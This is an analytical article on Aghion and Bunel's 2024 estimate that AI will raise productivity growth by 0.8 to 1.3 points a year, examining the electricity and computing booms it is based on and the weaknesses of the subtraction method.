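# Aghion and Bunel's estimate of AI's growth effect from the electricity and computing booms

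## The estimate and how it is calculated

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated in *AI and Growth* (2024) that artificial intelligence would raise productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the following decade. They based this range on two earlier technology booms, without using any data about AI. Productivity growth would rise by 1.3 points if AI had the same effect as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if it had the same effect as information and communication technology (ICT) did in the United States around 2000.

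Economists call electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Aghion (2024), in *The Growth and Employment Effects of AI*, puts AI in the same class, along with the steam engine. The comparison depends on this classification, since a technology useful to only one industry would give little reason to expect an economy-wide boom.

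Aghion works on innovation and growth at the Collège de France, INSEAD and the London School of Economics. He and Peter Howitt shared one half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and Joel Mokyr received the other half (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025). Bunel was an economist at the Banque de France, the French central bank, when the estimate came out, and moved to INSEAD in January 2026, according to INSEAD's *Simon Bunel* page. The two had already written *The Power of Creative Destruction* (2020) with Céline Antonin, as listed on the École normale supérieure's page about Bunel.

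### Three versions in 2024

Both figures first appeared in *AI* (2024), a government report by the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, in nearly the same sentences that Aghion and Bunel used in their paper three months later. France set up the commission in September 2023, with Aghion and Anne Bouverot as co-chairs and Bunel among the fifteen rapporteurs. It delivered the report to the French president on 13 March 2024, according to Bunel's lecture slides, *La productivité* (2025). In the June paper, Aghion and Bunel describe the result of their second method, which adds up gains task by task, as similar in size to the commission's, so they are comparing it with their own earlier work.

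Aghion presented a simpler version of the estimate at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco on 8 April, saying that "a conservative average" of the electricity and computing episodes would mean about 1% more growth in GDP per head for ten years. The plain average of 0.8 and 1.3 is 1.05, so the figure seems conservative only because it is rounded down. Aghion also switched from output per hour to output per person, which grow at the same rate only if hours worked per person stay constant. On a slide for the talk, Aghion warned that the benchmark "may be too pessimistic or too optimistic" (Aghion 2024, *Economic Impacts of AI*).

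The June paper added the historical averages behind the two numbers, and Aghion and Bunel call their analysis there "a very first step". The figures were the same as in March, but the stated delay before gains appear had changed. The commission wrote that electricity's gains took some twenty years to appear after its invention. In April, Aghion spoke of about ten years for such technologies in general, while the paper gives about thirty for electricity. This lag affects when a boom should start but is not used to calculate its size. Aghion and Bunel later repeated the 0.8–1.3 range in the newspaper article *What AI means for growth and jobs*.

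### The subtraction

Both figures refer to labour productivity, which is output divided by the hours people work to produce it. Firms can raise it by giving each worker more equipment, or by getting more out of the workers and equipment they already have. Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves out the gain from extra equipment, because it sets output against labour and capital combined. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014), in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, whose data Aghion and Bunel use, calculate it as

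TFP = Y / (K^0.3 × L^0.7)

where Y is GDP, K is the stock of equipment and buildings, and L is hours worked. It follows that labour productivity growth is roughly TFP growth plus 0.3 times the growth of capital per hour. If capital per hour grows by 2% a year, labour productivity grows by about 0.6% a year even when TFP stands still. The 0.8 and 1.3 points therefore include whatever part of each boom came from buying more motors or more computers.

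Aghion and Bunel calculate average annual labour productivity growth before, during and after each boom, then subtract the average before the boom from the average during it. The last column below follows from the same averages but does not appear in their paper.

| | Before | Boom | After | Boom minus before | Boom minus mean of before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, electricity | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
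| United States, ICT | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) | 0.8 points | 1.0 points |

Aghion and Bunel drop the years 1914–1920 so that the European averages exclude the First World War and the reconstruction that followed. They give no rule for choosing the other dates. The American boom runs from 1996 to 2007 in the calculation, but from 1995 to 2005 in the paper's discussion of competition and from 1995 to 2006 on Bunel's slides.

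The two ends of the range "0.8 to 1.3" are separate scenarios, one based on Europe's experience in the 1920s and the other on America's around 2000. Bunel lists them on separate lines, each with its own place and dates. The gap between them reflects only how much the two episodes differed. The range is not a confidence interval, because Aghion and Bunel state no level of statistical confidence. On this evidence, 1.0 is no more likely than 0.8, and the method does not rule out 0.3 or 3. Including a third episode, such as steam, might have widened the range without adding any information about AI.

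The size of each gain also depends on how fast the economy would have grown without the technology. By subtracting the earlier average, Aghion and Bunel assume that Europe would have kept growing at 1.8% a year without electrification, and the United States at 1.4% without ICT. But in both places, growth after the boom fell below its earlier rate. Perhaps an underlying slowdown had already begun during the boom and the new technology masked it. In that case, a baseline halfway between the earlier and later rates makes more sense, and the gains are 1.5 percentage points for Europe and 1.0 for the United States. Measured against the later rate alone, they would be 1.7 and 1.2, so the baseline Aghion and Bunel use gives the smallest gains of the three.

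There is a decent case for their choice. The years 1933–1938 fall in the decade of the Great Depression, and 2008–2017 begins with a financial crisis. Aghion and Bunel also argue that the computing boom produced a handful of dominant firms, which discouraged new competitors and slowed American growth. If they are right, computing partly caused the weak growth after 2007, and those years are a poor guide to how the economy would have grown without it.

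Whichever baseline is used, subtracting one average from another credits the whole acceleration to one technology. The figure therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods. Bergeaud and colleagues attribute the long productivity wave of the twentieth century to the internal combustion engine, chemistry and new means of communication as well as to electricity, and they place most of Europe's share of it after the Second World War. Other inventions would make 1.3 points too high for electricity alone, but the Depression, which began inside the 1921–1932 window, probably pulled that average down. Growth accounting can help separate such influences by splitting measured growth into the parts due to labour, capital, particular technologies and an unexplained remainder, but Aghion and Bunel do not apply it to either boom.

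### Where the averages come from

The six averages come from a database that Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat built while at the Banque de France. Their 2014 working paper covers thirteen countries from 1890 to 2012. They have since extended the database, now called the Long Term Productivity project, to 23 countries and update it yearly.

Bergeaud and colleagues calculate labour productivity from GDP, employment and average working time for every country and year. Most of the data for recent decades comes from national accounts. For earlier decades they rely on reconstructions by economists and historians, including Angus Maddison's long-run series. They also hold each country's borders fixed at their latest position. They concede that this requires strong assumptions and give Germany as their main example.

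Aghion and Bunel don't list the countries they mean by "Europe". The ready-made European series in the 2014 version is a "Euro Area" made up of Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, which accounted for 82% of the whole euro area's GDP in 2012. They probably used this series, in which case the figure of 1.3 points excludes Britain.

Bergeaud and colleagues warn that many of their figures, including recent ones, are uncertain. They vouch for orders of magnitude and large differences in growth rates, and it is not obvious that 0.8 points counts as large. Even modern official statistics can be revised by nearly that much. The FRED Blog (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compared successive estimates of US labour productivity growth for 1989–1995, which falls within Aghion and Bunel's "before" period. The estimate was 0.89% a year in September 1996,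 1.40% in February 2000 and 1.51% in June 2026, a total upward revision of 0.62 points. The blog's series covers only non-farm businesses, and revisions can also raise growth in the boom years, so one cannot simply subtract 0.62 from Aghion and Bunel's estimate. Still, a higher "before" average shrinks the gain unless the boom average rises with it.

Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2026) released a new version of the database in February 2026 after reviewing all their historical sources. The same subtraction on the new series may not give exactly 1.3 and 0.8.

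### What the range would mean for France

The commission converted the percentage points into euros. It started from an official projection that the French economy would grow by 1.35% a year in the medium term, then added 0.8 or 1.3 points for ten years:

- without AI, 1.0135^10 = 1.144, so GDP ends 14.4% above its starting level;
- with 0.8 points more, 1.0215^10 = 1.237, which is about 8% above the path without AI;
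- with 1.3 points more, 1.0265^10 = 1.299, which is about 14% above it.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission estimates that AI would add €250 billion to €420 billion to French GDP in 2034, roughly the value added of all French industry. The two amounts are consistent, since both imply a French GDP of about €3.1 trillion in 2034 without AI. But one passage in the Commission's report refers back to a gain of €500 billion by 2034, which is above that range. The Commission also writes in the executive summary that France's annual growth "could double". That is nearly true in the electricity scenario, where growth rises from 1.35% to 2.65%, but in the computing scenario it rises only to 2.15%, an increase of about 60%.

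To convert the productivity gain into GDP growth, the commission also assumes that employment does not change in response. GDP growth is the sum of growth in output per hour and growth in hours worked, so if AI led people to work fewer hours, part of the productivity gain would not appear in GDP. The commission takes France's underlying productivity growth to be 0.5% a year, and the estimate would more than double that, to 1.3% or 1.8%.

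Aghion and Bunel expect the faster growth to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI. A firm becomes more productive as it reorganises its work around a new tool, but it can make that change only once. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth until the market was saturated and left output per hour permanently higher. In the French example, growth would return to 1.35% after 2034, but GDP would remain 8% or 14% above the path without AI. The gap in euros would keep widening because it would be a fixed share of a growing economy.

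The estimate therefore depends on the ten-year horizon. A one-off gain of 8% adds about 0.8 points a year if adoption takes ten years, and about 0.4 if it takes twenty. Both boom periods in the table span twelve years, so the ten-year horizon does not come from the historical cases. At the same annual rates, French GDP would be about 10% or 17% higher after twelve years.

Aghion and Bunel's range excludes the possibility that AI could permanently raise growth by making research more productive, an effect they do not quantify. They believe growth rose this way after the invention of calculus and the improvements in lens polishing that made microbes visible. Bunel therefore calls the temporary gain a lower bound, although he and Aghion also think it could fall short because a few large firms already control much of the data and computing power that AI requires.

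## Electrification in Europe and the figure of 1.3 points

The higher of the two figures, 1.3 points, comes from a boom that began almost forty years after electric power first went on sale. Aghion and Bunel take their explanation for the delay from the economic historian Paul David, who argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that factories bought electric motors long before they reorganised their work around them. Aghion and Bunel also use the delay to predict when AI will start to raise productivity.

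### Why electricity took decades to raise output

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983) describes the drawbacks in *From Shafts to Wires*, a history of power in American factories. The whole system of shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, even if the work required a different order.

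Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor, so they could switch off idle departments. This "group drive" typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so these savings lowered total costs by less than 1%.

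Much larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Firms could now arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the shafts had hung. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an American engineering professor, summarised reports that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. But unit drive usually cost more to install. Each motor had to handle its machine's peak load, so a plant often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as under group drive.

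According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), most firms waited to electrify mainly because owners did not want to scrap plants that still worked and because power from utilities became cheap only after about 1914. By Devine's count, electric motors provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. In the 1920s American firms invested heavily in new plants, many of them designed around unit drive. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.5% a year from 1899 to 1914 and by 5.1% a year from 1919 to 1929.

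Little of that growth came from giving workers more equipment. In the series that Devine reproduces, manufacturing output rose by 64% between 1919 and 1929, while hours worked fell by 5% and capital rose by 8%. If capital has a weight of 0.3, as in the TFP formula above, the extra capital per hour added only about 0.4 points a year. Electrification even saved some capital, because a factory without heavy shafting could have lighter walls and fewer storeys.

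### Using the delay to date AI's effect

Aghion and Bunel apply electricity's thirty-year delay to AI. They count from the 1990s, when machine learning, in which computers find statistical patterns in data, began to gain ground on programs built from hand-written rules. Thirty years later is the 2020s, so they expect AI to affect productivity within a few years, and their estimate adds the extra growth from 2024. The French commission had counted a twenty-year delay for electricity and expected a shorter one for generative AI.

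The history of electricity can give a delay of twenty, thirty or forty years, depending on the dates chosen. About forty years passed between Edison's first power station and the American boom of the early 1920s. The delay is thirty years if the gains began in the 1910s, as Aghion and Bunel write, although the European boom in their own calculation starts in 1921. It is twenty years if counted from about 1900, when electric motors still drove less than a twentieth of factory machinery.

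The starting date for AI matters even more. The table shows when a boom would begin under each combination.

| Starting point for AI | After 20 years | After 30 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding conference of AI research, 1956 | 1976 | 1986 | 1996 |
| Rise of machine learning, about 1995 | 2015 | 2025 | 2035 |
| Neural network wins a major image-recognition contest, 2012 | 2032 | 2042 | 2052 |
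| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 2042 | 2052 | 2062 |

Only two of the twelve dates fall in the forecast decade, 2024 to 2034, and one of those is near the end of that decade. The thirty-year rule supports the forecast only if the count starts in the 1990s. That start is debatable for generative AI, because the electricity count starts when a factory could first buy power, and few firms could buy anything like ChatGPT before the 2020s.

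There are better reasons to expect a short delay. A factory owner in 1900 had to wait for cheap power and often for a new building, whereas an office worker can use a chatbot on the computer already on their desk. But this argument depends on what firms must change before they can use AI well, and the number of years electricity took is weak evidence of that.

David and Wright themselves warned against forecasting from the electricity case. They estimated that computers had spread about as far through the American economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through American factories by around 1900. They thought this was a good reason not to give up on computers too early, but that it could not show whether or when a boom would follow. The outcome depended on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make.

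### Europe between the wars

David's account fits the American boom of the 1920s well, but Aghion and Bunel apply it to Europe in 1921–1932, where it fits much less well. Bergeaud and colleagues date the American productivity wave to the years between the wars, but Europe's mostly to after 1945. Aghion said much the same in a lecture at the Collège de France in November 2024. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) attributes the delay in the full development of electrified mass production in western Europe and Japan to the upheavals of the 1920s and 1930s, and then the war.

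Data on electricity use also point to a later European boom. In *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2002) compared factories in the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, and found that British and German manufacturers in 1925 used about as much electricity per worker as American ones had in 1912. In a later paper that adds France, *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, they estimate that the four countries other than the United States reached the American level of 1920 only in the mid-1930s. If Europe needed that much electricity for its own boom, the boom should have begun just when growth in Aghion and Bunel's data drops to 1.4%.

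David and Wright viewed Britain more favourably. They thought the spread of electric power in its manufacturing had essentially matched America's by the end of the 1930s. The two accounts may use different measures, since many British factories could have installed electric motors while using far less power per worker than American ones. One reason for the gap was the price of electricity, which Ristuccia and Solomou calculate was about 50% higher for British manufacturers than for American ones in 1935.

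If electricity was still spreading, something else probably helped to raise European growth to 3.1%. The obvious candidate is recovery from the First World War. Leaving out 1914–1920 removes only the bad years. Europe had still not fully recovered by the start of 1921, and any catch-up growth after that is counted as part of the boom.

If European output per hour had stood still for the seven omitted years and then returned to its pre-war path by 1932, nineteen years of growth at the pre-war rate of 1.8% would have had to fit into twelve years. That requires growth of about 2.9% a year, which is 1.1 points above the pre-war rate. Catch-up could therefore account for most of the 1.3 points even if electricity brought no lasting gain.

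Germany shows that the concern is realistic. On Ristuccia and Solomou's figures, labour productivity in German manufacturing was about 4% lower in 1925 than in 1913. It then grew by 3.9% a year until 1929, but average annual growth for 1913–1929 was only 0.7%, compared with 2.7% for 1902–1913. Ristuccia and Solomou conclude that German industry did not return to its pre-1914 trend before the Second World War.

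Recovery and electrification are hard to separate, because a firm that rebuilds or re-equips a factory probably installs modern motors. Ristuccia and Solomou think electricity may have helped German industry grow quickly despite defeat, hyperinflation and the Depression. The 1.1 points in the example therefore shouldn't be subtracted from 1.3.

The Depression years at the end of the window distort the figure in the other direction. German manufacturing productivity growth, for example, slowed to 2.3% a year after 1929. There is no particular reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out.

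### What other countries and periods would give

The results of electrification varied widely by country. The table applies the same subtraction to labour productivity in manufacturing. The American rates come from David and Wright and the others from Ristuccia and Solomou.

| Country | Growth before | Growth during electrification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5% (1899–1914) | 5.1% (1919–1929) | 3.6 points |
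| Japan | 0.9% (1896–1927) | 3.1% (1927–1938) | 2.2 points |
| Britain | 1.3% (1870–1913) | 2.5% (1929–1937) | 1.2 points |
| Germany | 2.7% (1902–1913) | 2.8% (1925–1938) | 0.1 points |

These differences cover only manufacturing, so they aren't directly comparable with the 1.3 points for the whole European economy. A rough conversion is possible for the United States because the acceleration of the 1920s came almost entirely from manufacturing. If manufacturing produced about a quarter of American output, 3.6 points there would add about 0.9 points to economy-wide growth.

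Even that may be too high, because the American calculation also leaves out the war years. Ristuccia and Solomou include those years and average over complete economic cycles, which reduces the lasting acceleration in American manufacturing to about 1 point. The same conversion gives 0.25 points for the whole economy. This leaves out smaller gains in mining, transport and utilities, and any gain from workers moving into more productive industries, so the American figure could be somewhat higher. Still, the United States had the clearest electricity boom, and its figure seems to be below 1.3 points.

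Britain's whole-economy increase was also small. According to the estimates that David and Wright quote, TFP growth rose by 0.25 points, from 0.45% a year in 1873–1913 to 0.70% in 1924–1937. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose much more, from 0.6% to 1.9%. British manufacturers were using less capital per unit of output in these years, so the difference between TFP and labour productivity may not matter much for them.

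Moving the European window to the period that the database's creators prefer has the opposite effect. Output per hour in western Europe grew by roughly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, a little over 3 points faster than the 1.8% before the First World War. This gain should not all be credited to electricity, since Europe was also rebuilding after the Second World War and adopting cars, chemicals and American production methods. As Bergeaud and colleagues point out, a country behind the leader can copy innovations more cheaply than the leader can make them.

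The method can give estimates for electricity from about 0.25 points to more than 3, depending on the country and years. Aghion and Bunel's figure of 1.3 is within that range, but they don't justify choosing interwar Europe over the United States, where the link between growth and electricity is strongest.

### How much of the growth electricity explains

Even in the United States, electrification was only one cause of faster productivity growth. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major manufacturing industries after 1919, which suggests a common cause. They identify two, electrification and the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914. Industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, and employers responded by hiring more selectively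 and keeping workers longer.

In Britain, data from individual industries provide weaker evidence that electricity raised productivity. Ristuccia and Solomou found at best a moderate correlation between electricity use and productivity in 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Five years is a short time to see the effects of reorganising a factory. But from this result and the differences between countries, they concluded that electricity gave no general boost to productivity. In 2002 they had still thought it could explain the acceleration in three of their four countries.

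In *The role of production factor quality and technology diffusion*, Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2016) try to separate electricity's contribution from other influences in 17 rich countries from 1890 to 2013. They begin with ordinary growth accounting, then estimate how much of TFP growth reflects better-educated workers and newer equipment, and how much reflects the spread of electricity and ICT.

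For education, they replace the earlier production formula with

Y = TFP × K^α × (e^(θS) × L)^(1−α)

where S is average years of schooling, θ is the return to an extra year, and α is the weight of capital. If θ is 7% and α is 0.3, one more year of schooling raises output per hour by about 5% for a given amount of capital per hour. Earlier studies of whole economies put θ anywhere between 4% and 15%, so the share of growth credited to education depends heavily on this number. For equipment, the authors calculate its average age, which ranged from about four to eight years, on the view that newer machines contain better technology.

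Bergeaud and colleagues measure the spread of electricity by the kilowatt-hours a country produces per inhabitant, and that of ICT by the stock of ICT capital. A simple correlation with productivity would be misleading, because rich countries can afford more of both. They therefore use instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies only on differences in technology use that a country's own productivity should not have caused.

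Education matters most among the improvements in labour and capital, while the age of equipment has a small effect. Even with these improvements counted, capital and labour explain less than half of labour productivity growth in the largest countries except Japan. Electricity and ICT account for some of the rest. Their spread helps explain why the United States pulled ahead in the 1930s and 1940s, and it explains part of the later ICT wave. With everything included, Bergeaud and colleagues still cannot explain 0.6 to 1 point of annual growth, or a large share of either wave.

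That remainder is big compared with a gain of 1.3 points. Some of it may still be due to electricity, because kilowatt-hours per inhabitant include household lighting and do not measure whether factories rearranged their machines, which David found to be the main source of gains. Bergeaud and colleagues suspect that the missing growth came from changes in production, management and finance. Electric motors made some of those changes possible, but others might have happened anyway.

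Conventional growth accounting has a similar weakness. It measures the electrical equipment that firms bought and the efficiency gains of the industries that produced electricity, but it does not easily capture what customers gained by reorganising their work, so it probably understates electricity's effect. Aghion and Bunel's subtraction includes those gains but cannot separate them from the postwar recovery.

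## The computing boom in the United States and the figure of 0.8 points

The lower figure, 0.8 points, is easier to check than the figure for electricity. American statistics include firms' investment in computers, software and communications equipment, so economists can estimate how much of the faster growth came from that equipment. They attribute nearly four-fifths of the acceleration in the late 1990s to it, but only about a quarter after 2000.

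### How computing raised productivity

The boom began with the companies that made chips and computers. The number of components on a chip doubled every one to two years, so each new generation of machines did far more for the same money. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh report in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2007) that, adjusted for quality, ICT equipment prices fell 3.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, and 8.6% a year between 1995 and 2000. Productivity rose directly in the industries that made this equipment, because they produced much more computing power with the same labour and capital.

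Other firms responded by buying more. ICT investment grew by 13.5% a year from 1987 to 1995 and by 22.2% a year from 1995 to 2000, when it made up about a third of all business investment apart from housing. This raised labour productivity by giving each worker more equipment.

Firms also had to change how they worked. A retailer gained little from putting a computer in each shop until it linked its tills to its warehouses and suppliers. In *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2022) give Walmart and Amazon as examples of firms whose business models and logistics were hard for rivals to copy.

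Computers had been in offices for decades by then. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David explained the delay by comparing computers with electric motors. Another, simpler explanation is that computers were too small a share of the economy's inputs to raise overall growth by much, however good they were. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that share at less than 1% between 1980 and 1992.

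### How much of the boom came from ICT

Growth accounting treats labour productivity growth as a sum:

growth in output per hour = contribution of ICT equipment per hour + contribution of other equipment and buildings per hour + contribution of workers' skills + TFP growth in making ICT + TFP growth in the rest of the economy

Each contribution is a growth rate multiplied by a weight. For example, the industries that made ICT produced less than 5% of American output, but their TFP grew by about 9.5% a year between 1990 and 2005, so they contributed about 0.4 points a year.

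The table compares growth during the boom with growth before it. The first row is Oliner and Sichel's estimate from 2000, as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco reports it. The next two come from Jorgenson and colleagues, and the last is the average of those two.

| Periods compared | Rise in labour productivity growth | From using ICT | From making ICT | ICT's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
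| 1996–1999 and 1991–1995 | 1.04 points | 0.45 | 0.37 | 79% |
| 1995–2000 and 1973–1995 | 1.22 points | 0.61 | 0.34 | 78% |
| 2000–2005 and 1973–1995 | 1.60 points | 0.23 | 0.16 | 24% |
| 1995–2005 and 1973–1995 | 1.41 points | 0.42 | 0.25 | 48% |

In Jorgenson and colleagues' data, ICT added about 0.67 points over the whole decade, close to the 0.8 that Aghion and Bunel credit to it. But the total acceleration in that data is 1.41 points, much larger than Aghion and Bunel's. Jorgenson and colleagues leave out the government, use a longer, slower baseline period, and stop before the weak years of 2006 and 2007. If ICT's 48% share also holds for Aghion and Bunel's acceleration, ICT accounts for only about 0.4 of their 0.8 points.

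Whether 0.4 is too low depends on what caused the rest. After 2001's recession, firms cut working hours, which left more equipment for each remaining hour. This partly explains why labour productivity grew faster after 2000 than before, even though growth in ICT investment fell to 1.7% a year. Jorgenson and colleagues expected that effect to fade. TFP growth outside the ICT industries also rose, which could be a delayed effect of reorganising around the computers bought in the 1990s. As support for this view, Jorgenson and colleagues cite work by Susanto Basu and John Fernald linking TFP growth to earlier growth in ICT equipment.

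The economist Robert Gordon was more sceptical. In 2000 he attributed a large part of the late-1990s acceleration to the business cycle and found no sign that computers had raised TFP in the rest of the economy. He later added that preparations for the year-2000 computer bug had inflated investment. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) cites an estimate that errors in measuring trade prices produced about an eighth of the rise in labour productivity growth after 1995, equivalent to 0.1 of the 0.8 points.

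The subtraction could also understate ICT's importance, because ICT was already adding 0.65 points a year between 1973 and 1995. Its full contribution between 1995 and 2005 was about 1.3 points a year, and the 0.67 is only the increase. The full contribution may be the better comparison for a technology that starts from almost nothing. But it probably overstates what the economy gained, because without computers, firms would have spent some of the money on other equipment.

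### Why the boom ended

Few forecasters predicted the boom or its end. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office expected productivity outside farming to grow by about 1.2% a year over the next decade. By January 2001 it expected 2.7%. In 2007 Jorgenson and colleagues projected productivity growth of 2.5% a year in the private economy and saw little evidence that the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s would return. According to *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*, labour productivity in American business grew by 3.22% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.33% a year from 2004 to 2015.

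Bergeaud and colleagues find a downward break in American labour productivity growth in 2005 and one in TFP growth in 2006. Both came before the financial crisis, so the crisis cannot have started the slowdown.

Some economists suspect that the statistics missed part of the later growth. Official figures showed microprocessor prices falling much more slowly after the mid-2000s, and Byrne and colleagues argue that these figures may have substantially understated the fall. But chip production was only about 0.5% of American business output by then, so even if chipmakers' productivity had grown ten points a year faster than the figures showed, the direct effect on overall growth would have been about 0.05 points.

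Free online services are harder to value, so larger gains from them could go unmeasured. But measurement errors could explain the slowdown only if they got worse after 2004. Aghion and colleagues report earlier research, some of it their own, that found no significant increase. The errors would also have to account for a very large shortfall in output. If productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, American businesses would have produced $2.9 trillion more in 2015, at 2009 prices.

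Gordon's explanation is that firms had already made the main gains, and the data fit this fairly well. ICT's contribution fell back to 0.64 points a year in 2004–2012, slightly less than in 1974–1995. TFP growth outside the ICT industries rose from 0.14% a year before the boom to 0.94% during it, then fell to 0.06%, as one would expect if firms reorganised once and then had little left to change. The United States also lost some of the gain from making ICT as production moved abroad. The share of business output from computers, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70% from its peak in 2000.

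Byrne and colleagues argued that the revolution wasn't over, because chip technology was still advancing quickly. They thought productivity growth could return to its long-run average of 2.25% a year or exceed it. But better chips raise productivity elsewhere only if firms find new uses for them. In manufacturing, trade and services, TFP grew by just 0.37% a year from 2006 to 2019.

### The expansion of the most efficient firms

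Aghion and Bunel prefer a different explanation, from the 2022 paper by Aghion and colleagues, which is meant to account for both the boom and the slowdown with one cause. Some firms are permanently more efficient than others, but each additional product line costs more to run than the last, which stops the most efficient firms from taking over the economy. When those costs fall, efficient firms expand into more markets and replace weaker producers, so productivity grows faster for a time. In an earlier abstract, Aghion and colleagues suggested that the costs fell "perhaps due to accelerating IT advances".

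The expansion later discourages innovation. In the model, a firm that invents a better version of a product can raise its price only until customers would switch to the next-best producer. Its markup is therefore

price ÷ cost = quality improvement × (own efficiency ÷ rival's efficiency)

Aghion and colleagues estimate that an innovation improves a product by about 25% and that the best firms are about 18% more efficient than the rest. An ordinary firm that overtakes another ordinary firm can charge about 25% more than its costs, which makes its profit about 20% of sales. If it overtakes one of the best firms, it can charge only about 5% more than its costs (1.246 ÷ 1.183 = 1.05), and its profit is about 5% of sales. As the best firms spread, more innovators face the lower profit, so firms spend less on research.

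Market shares did shift in this way. The largest 0.4% of firms in an average American industry made 46% of its sales in 1987 and 58% in 2012. When Aghion and colleagues fit the model to that change, falling costs explain 0.31 points of a 1.31-point rise in TFP growth and 0.56 points of the 1.74-point fall that followed. Another version, in which the best firms become even more efficient relative to the rest, explains 0.32 points of the rise and 0.95 points of the fall. The expansion of efficient firms accounts for about a quarter of the boom and between about a third and a little over half of the slowdown.

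Aghion and Bunel go beyond the model when they blame weak competition policy for letting Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft control whole sectors and deter new firms. The model has a fixed number of firms, so it cannot represent start-ups being shut out. Innovation falls in the model because firms face tougher rivals, which is not what one would expect from weak competition. Peter Klenow and Huiyu Li, two of the model's co-authors, also concluded in separate work that innovation by large existing firms drove most of the boom and most of the slowdown, and that the entry and exit of firms played a smaller part.

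### Why concentration could hold AI back

Aghion and Bunel worry that AI could suffer from the same problem sooner. The big technology companies grew up during the ICT wave and helped to raise growth before they began to hold it back, but they are already dominant at the start of the AI wave. A new AI company needs data and a lot of computing power, which in practice means specialised chips or rented space in a data centre. A few large firms control much of the supply, and Aghion and colleagues name Amazon and Microsoft as dominant in cloud computing. Such suppliers can charge high prices and have a reason to disadvantage customers who compete with their own AI products. Aghion and Bunel therefore want governments to adapt competition policy to AI.

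This is a reasonable concern, but the 2022 model supports it only indirectly. The model describes rivalry between sellers of finished products and doesn't include a supplier that controls something every innovator needs. Aghion and Bunel also don't reduce their range to allow for concentration.

The model gives a rough size for one part of the risk. Today's slow growth already reflects any harm that dominant firms are doing, so subtracting that harm from AI's gain would count it twice. But AI might lack the early burst of growth that came from efficient firms expanding into new markets. If that burst produced a quarter of the ICT boom and AI brings nothing similar, the estimate falls from 0.8 points to about 0.6. AI could also start another round of expansion, though, by making large organisations cheaper to run.

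### Europe's missing boom

Europe had access to the same computers but did not have a comparable boom. Bergeaud and colleagues find an upward break in American productivity growth in the mid-1990s, which they date to 1998 using a statistical test. In the euro area they find a downward break, in 1995 for TFP and 1996 for labour productivity.

In the fifteen countries in the European Union before 2004, output per hour grew by roughly 2.4% a year between 1973 and 1995 and by about 1.5% a year over the following decade. Aghion and Bunel's subtraction would give an ICT effect of about minus 0.9 points. The exact figure depends on the countries and years, but because growth slowed, the result would probably be negative for the euro area too.

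Computers almost certainly did not make Europe less productive. Bergeaud and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to job subsidies and cuts in payroll taxes, which brought less productive workers into employment. In Spain, a building boom drew workers into construction, where productivity was low. If these changes are a good reason to reject minus 0.9 as the effect of computing in Europe, the business cycle and the fall in working hours are a good reason to be cautious about plus 0.8 in the United States.

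Europe also adopted ICT more slowly, except in Britain, and the delay was especially marked in services. Bergeaud and colleagues cite research that attributes the delay to lower levels of education and stricter regulation of labour and product markets. A shop that cannot easily change its opening hours or its staff's duties has less to gain from a new stock-control system.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission found that industries that made digital technology or used it heavily explain almost all of the gap between French and American growth from 1997 to 2006. Yet by applying the American figure of 0.8 points to France, the commission assumed that France would gain as much from AI as the United States had from computers, even though France had failed to match those earlier gains. The commission also warned that French companies had adopted AI more slowly and less thoroughly than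 American, British or Scandinavian ones over the previous decade.

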